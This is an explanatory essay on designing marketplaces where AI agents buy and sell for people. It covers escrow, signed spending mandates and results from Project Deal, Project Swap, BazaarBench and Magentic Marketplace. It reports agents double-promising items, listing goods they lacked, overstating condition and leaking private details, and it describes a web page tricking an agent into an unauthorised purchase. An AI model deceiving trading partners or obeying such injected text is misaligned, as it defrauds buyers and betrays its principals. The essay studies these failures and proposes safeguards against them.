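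The platform can also stop a seller from promising one item to two buyers. When a seller accepts an offer, the platform checks that the item is marked "available" and changes the mark to "reserved". Any later acceptance fails the check. The check and the change have to happen in a single step, or two acceptances that arrive together could both pass.

If buyers can reserve items, a hostile buyer with fifty accounts could reserve a seller's whole stock and never pay. The platform can prevent this by reserving an item only after the buyer's money has arrived.

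### Escrow

A platform can't move a bicycle by changing a record. For physical goods it can use *escrow*, where a third party holds the buyer's money until the buyer has the goods. For a $65 bike, the steps are:

| Event | Where the $65 is |
|---|---|
| The buyer pays | In escrow |
| The seller sends the bike | In escrow |
| The buyer confirms that it arrived as described | With the seller |
| The buyer complains instead | In escrow until someone decides |
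| The buyer does nothing before the deadline | Wherever the rules say |

The seller knows the money exists before sending the bike, but can't collect it and disappear the same day. The software can also guarantee that it pays out the $65 exactly once.

The rule for a silent buyer has to favour either the buyer or the seller. If the money goes to the seller, a buyer whose agent misses the deadline may pay for nothing. If it goes back to the buyer, anyone can get a free bike by staying silent. A courier's record helps by showing that the parcel was delivered, but it doesn't show what was inside. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a human eBay seller who sent empty packages.

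### Signed spending limits

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, deals with the buyer's authority to pay. It uses *mandates*, statements that the user signs cryptographically. If the user is present, they sign the final basket and price. If they want the agent to buy something later, they sign conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date.

Suppose a user signs a mandate for running shoes costing at most $120 in total. A web page then tricks the user's agent into ordering a $900 watch. The agent can't change the signed limit, so a payment firm that checks the mandate will refuse the order.

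The firm also has to keep a running total. If two shops each check a $100 order against the $120 limit, both orders pass and the user spends $200. To prevent this, one component must record the amount spent so far, *s*, and accept a new payment *p* only if *s* + *p* ≤ 120. This is a token bucket that never refills.

A mandate protects the user's money better than it ensures that the user gets what they wanted. Software can check "at most $120" exactly, but someone has to interpret "comfortable", so an agent can stay within its mandate and still spend all $120 on shoes that don't fit.

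### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded over Slack, the office messaging system, under these rules:

- Everyone had a budget of $100. The company added what they earned, subtracted what they spent and paid out the balance as a gift card.
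- Software called on agents in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal.
- Agents negotiated in ordinary language, with no set procedure.
- People couldn't intervene or approve deals, an arrangement that Anthropic does not recommend for real use.

The company ran the market four times in parallel, but people exchanged goods based on only one run. In that run every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

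The same broken folding bike, with the same human buyer and seller, sold for $38 when Haiku acted for the seller and $65 when Opus did. That was an extreme case, but across all items that sold more than once, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences given the median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

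People didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). These averages could hide unfairness, since complaints from opposite sides would cancel out. But 28 people had each model once in the mixed runs and ranked their results without knowing which was which. Of these, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance.

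The rules limited the stakes and stopped fast agents from getting more turns, but they did not set prices. If the seller would take as little as $30 for the bike and the buyer would pay up to $80, a price of either $38 or $65 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and which one they reach depends on bargaining skill.

A platform could remove this advantage by setting a price of $50 that each side can only accept or refuse. But then a seller who needs $55 won't sell, even to a buyer who would pay $80. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some loss of this kind is generally unavoidable when each side knows only its own value, trade is voluntary and nobody subsidises it.

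The platform can also decide what the agents learn about each other. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) simulates trades in which an agent may see the other agent's ranking of the goods, its exact values, or neither. A ranking can reveal a swap that would help both sides, but not the exchange rate the other side would accept. Exact values would reveal that rate too, but in the bike sale the seller's agent would also learn from them that it could ask for $80.

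### Project Swap

The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), made it easier to measure how well people did. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. The participants also ranked ten books themselves so the researchers could check how well the agents had represented them.

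In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen and colleagues report that the 201 participants scored 0.55 on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. Imprecise representation of their preferences caused 85% of the shortfall, or about 0.29 of the 0.34. Everything else, including trading mistakes, accounted for about 0.05.

The agents' rankings agreed with their principals' on 61% of pairs of books. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 from random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is still a weak basis for trading on someone's behalf.

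If everyone starts with one book and agents can only swap one book for another, a platform that records both transfers in one step can guarantee that everyone always has exactly one book, but not that they will want to read it.

Better trading rules might recover some of the last 0.05. Suppose Ana wants Ben's book, Ben wants Cara's and Cara wants Ana's. No two of them want to swap, but a three-way trade would give each of them the book they want. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that kidney exchanges use the same logic to match patients with donors. Such methods usually need each participant's full ranking, which is hard to get when a catalogue has hundreds of products. The survey suggests that agents could instead report how much their principals care about a few features, which for books might be length, genre and difficulty. Agents would still get these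 weights from a short conversation, so a longer or better interview would probably help more than a better matching rule.

### BazaarBench

Project Deal's participants were colleagues who would meet to exchange their goods, so cheating would have been awkward. BazaarBench instead simulates markets among strangers. Each of its three markets had 100 agents and goods from a sample of eBay listings. Each market ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini for 30 simulated days.

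Wang and colleagues then copied each market and let one model control 20 of the agents for another seven days. They tested the same three models plus GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B under three sets of instructions, for a total of 45 runs. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned, describe it truthfully and keep personal information private. Another set added sales targets and deadlines. The adversarial set told agents to get money out of other traders, for example by listing goods they didn't have.

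By design, the platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, and each of the five models promised the same item to several buyers under ordinary instructions. The table totals the failures across all five models and three markets. The last column lists rules that might help, which the study did not test.

| Failure | Ordinary: attempted | Ordinary: carried through | Adversarial: attempted | Adversarial: carried through | Possible rule |
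|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising one item to several buyers | 71 | 58 | 116 | 96 | Reserve items |
| Listing an item the seller doesn't own | 34 | 7 | 233 | 61 | Store goods before listing them |
| Overstating an item's condition | 9 | 2 | 1,056 | 142 | Inspect before paying |
| Confirming a deal too early | 188 | 88 | 284 | 97 | Refuse early confirmations |
| Exposing personal information or moving off the platform | 1,011 | 269 | 2,056 | 366 | Strip private details from photos |

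Reserving items would eliminate the failures in the top row, provided each listing corresponds to one real item. It would matter most under time pressure. With sales targets and deadlines, attempts to promise an item twice rose from 71 to 107, and every model made more of them. In those runs, tested agents completed 170 purchases in which the seller had promised the item twice, the item was missing, or the seller had overstated its condition. Of these, 161 involved a double promise.

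The other rules are less certain to hold. During the first 30 days, the platform blocked listings whose titles didn't match the seller's inventory, but 292 of 318 attempts to list something the seller didn't own still reached other agents. Ten of the 31 possible actions also let agents write free text, which the platform stored without interpreting. An agent can use any of these ten actions to share a phone number or offer to settle the deal elsewhere.

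Under adversarial instructions, tested sellers' deals went through with a missing item or an overstated condition 33.4% of the time, up from 15.4%. The rate reached 55.5% for GPT-5.4 but rose only from 13.1% to 16.2% for GPT-5.5.

These figures exaggerate the danger for goods that people collect in person. The simulated inspection only returned the quality value stored with the listing, so a buyer could "inspect" a vacuum cleaner that didn't exist and then pay for it. Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated the results on the assumption that an inspection always reveals the problem and the buyer then refuses. This is how much the tested agents earned per week on average:

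| | Ordinary instructions | Adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| As the platform recorded it | $20 | $33 |
| If inspections work | $17.65 | $18.18 |

The extra profit under adversarial instructions falls from about $13 to 53 cents. Only 14 of the 370 bad deals remain after the recalculation, and all 14 were shipments, which buyers in the simulation could not inspect. An escrow service for shipped goods should therefore give the buyer time to open the parcel before it pays the seller.

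### Magentic Marketplace and the reward for speed

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, is a simulation in which customers' agents search for businesses, receive proposals and pay. Its experiments used 100 customers and 300 businesses, with models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. All of them strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so responding quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. Wang and colleagues point out that each trial covers just one transaction, so the simulation can't show whether a bad reputation would eventually drive customers away.

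A platform could collect proposals for a minute and then show them in random order. An agent might still pick the first one it sees, but no business could get that position by being fast. The customer would do no better, since the proposal shown first may be as poor as the one submitted fastest.

Chen and colleagues tested a similar rule in a simulated prediction market, where traders bet on whether an event will happen. When the fast agents were simple programs, matching all orders in periodic batches raised slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 9.2. When Claude models supplied the forecasts, batching no longer protected the slow traders, and their results fell by about 0.8, so a rule that protects people from one kind of agent may do little against another. Claude's forecasts were more moderate, and as a result the agents no longer traded far ahead of everybody else.

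### Paying for reports or for evidence

Platforms also need information about the outside world, and how they pay for it affects what they get. The same simulation had up to 60 contracts, each on whether a dataset would be released within 12 days. A monitor looked for evidence, and a reviewer used it to decide which side of each contract had won. Other outlets often repeated news without adding anything.

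When the platform paid the monitor only for new evidence, the reviewer settled an average of 0.80 contracts wrongly per simulated world. When it paid for every report, the monitor also posted repeats of earlier evidence, and the average rose to 2.22. Wrong settlements were higher with payment per report in 34 of the 40 worlds.

In the model, the chance of a wrong settlement falls exponentially with the reviewer's effort, and reading repeats uses up that effort. Suppose an ambiguous contract has a 20% chance of a wrong settlement with no review, and two units of effort cut this to 0.2 × *e*⁻² = 2.7%. If the reviewer spends one of those units reading repeats, the chance is 0.2 × *e*⁻¹ = 7.4%.

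Chen and colleagues say that the result holds "largely by construction", because they assumed that the monitor would post repeats if paid to and that repeats would waste the reviewer's time. The simulation therefore doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real platform. The assumptions are plausible, though, and language models make repeats very easy to write.

Paying for new evidence also has the awkward side effect of favoring people with the stronger model. In six simulated worlds where Claude models read the news, these people earned 12.5 units more per episode than people with the weaker model when the platform paid for new evidence (the units don't correspond to a real currency). When it paid per report, the gap was only 2.9 units, which could have been chance.

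Paying only for new evidence requires someone to judge which evidence is new. Ten reports from ten copies of one model may effectively be one source, just as the ten copies may effectively be one voter.

### Cancellations, disputes and liability

In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, without breaking any rule. The simplest remedy is to give the principal a fixed period, such as 24 hours, to cancel the purchase.

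An agent could abuse free cancellation by booking five hotels, keeping the cheapest and cancelling the rest on the last day. A $5 fee per cancellation would make this cost $20, but would also charge people for honest mistakes. If a buyer resells a snowboard, undoing the first sale may mean taking it from a third person. To prevent this, the platform can block resale and keep the money in escrow until the cancellation window closes. But cancelling a deal can't undo everything, such as an agent revealing its principal's address to the other side.

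When the two sides disagree about the facts, someone has to judge. Signed mandates, listings and messages can show what each side agreed to, but not whether the bike's brakes worked. Judging may also cost more than the goods are worth. The median price in Project Deal was $12, so paying a human reviewer $20 a case makes no sense for most of its items. If the platform refunds every complaint instead, agents can file false ones at almost no cost. A small deposit that the loser forfeits would discourage this, but would also put off some buyers with honest complaints.

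Chen and colleagues suggest that agents gather the evidence and people decide contested cases. The contract should specify in advance which sources count, and a decision should become final only after a period in which anyone can challenge it. This would suit large transactions better than $12 ones.

Somebody also has to bear the losses that remain. A sensible starting point is to charge whoever could most easily have prevented them:

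- If a payment exceeds the signed limit, the firm that approved it pays.
- If the goods are missing or not as described, the seller pays.
- If the agent stays within its limit but ignores its instructions, its developer pays.

The last rule will cause the most arguments, because the developer will often say that the instructions were vague, and instructions given in a five-minute chat probably are.

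The law does not yet settle these questions. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reported in August that an industry body with 40 members governs the standard agents use to spend money, and that the US government had issued no rules of its own. Most US states have long had a law under which software can make a binding contract for its user, so Anthropic's stronger claim that legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet" goes a little too far. But the fact that a contract is binding doesn't determine who pays when the agent should never have made it.

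None of these remedies would have helped the bike's owner, because nobody cheated, the agent followed its instructions, and a seller who thinks $38 is fair has no reason to complain. A platform could show people what similar items sold for, so they at least know when to look for a better agent.

### Trusting the operator

Every guarantee above assumes that the operator runs the software as promised. A dishonest operator could take the money in escrow. If a platform handles 10,000 deals a day at $20 each and holds the money for three days, it has $600,000 of other people's money at any time. The operator could also cheat less visibly. If it knows that the seller would accept $30 for the bike and the buyer would pay $80, it could pose as a buyer at $31, pose as a seller at $79, and keep the $48 difference. Both agents would see an ordinary sale at a price their principals had approved.

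A company whose agents trade there can do little about this by itself. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, compare systems that one organisation governs with marketplaces that several organisations share under common rules. In a shared marketplace, no company directly controls the whole, and many available safeguards depend on what others do.

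The usual solution is to divide the operator's powers. A bank can hold the money in escrow, and an independent body can decide disputes. Chen and colleagues warn particularly against letting an operator trade in a market whose results it also decides, because it could profit from a false result. They would keep the two roles separate even if combining them were cheaper.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a stricter division of roles, in which separate bodies write the rules, carry out the work and judge the results, and a blockchain records what each one does. Ruan works for a foundation whose token would pay for this system, and so has an interest in promoting it. The system would also still require trust. A blockchain run by ten firms can stop any one of them from moving the escrow money, as long as no more than three are dishonest, but it can't check what was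 delivered, so all ten could honestly record a delivery even if the box was empty.

Outsiders can also check some of the operator's work. If the operator publishes a signed list of sales, anyone can see whether it sold one ticket twice. If the buyer and seller each receive a copy of the deal signed by the other, the operator can't report a price of $31 to one and $79 to the other. The operator could still invent a trader who buys from one and sells to the other, so someone else has to verify identities.

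The choice of agent may be harder to check than the payments. In Project Deal, Anthropic wrote the rules, ran the market and supplied the agents on both sides, and it didn't tell people which model was bargaining for them. The experiment required this arrangement, but on a commercial platform it would let the operator decide which sellers get $38 for a bike and which get $65 by assigning their agents. Traders would therefore want the right to bring their own.
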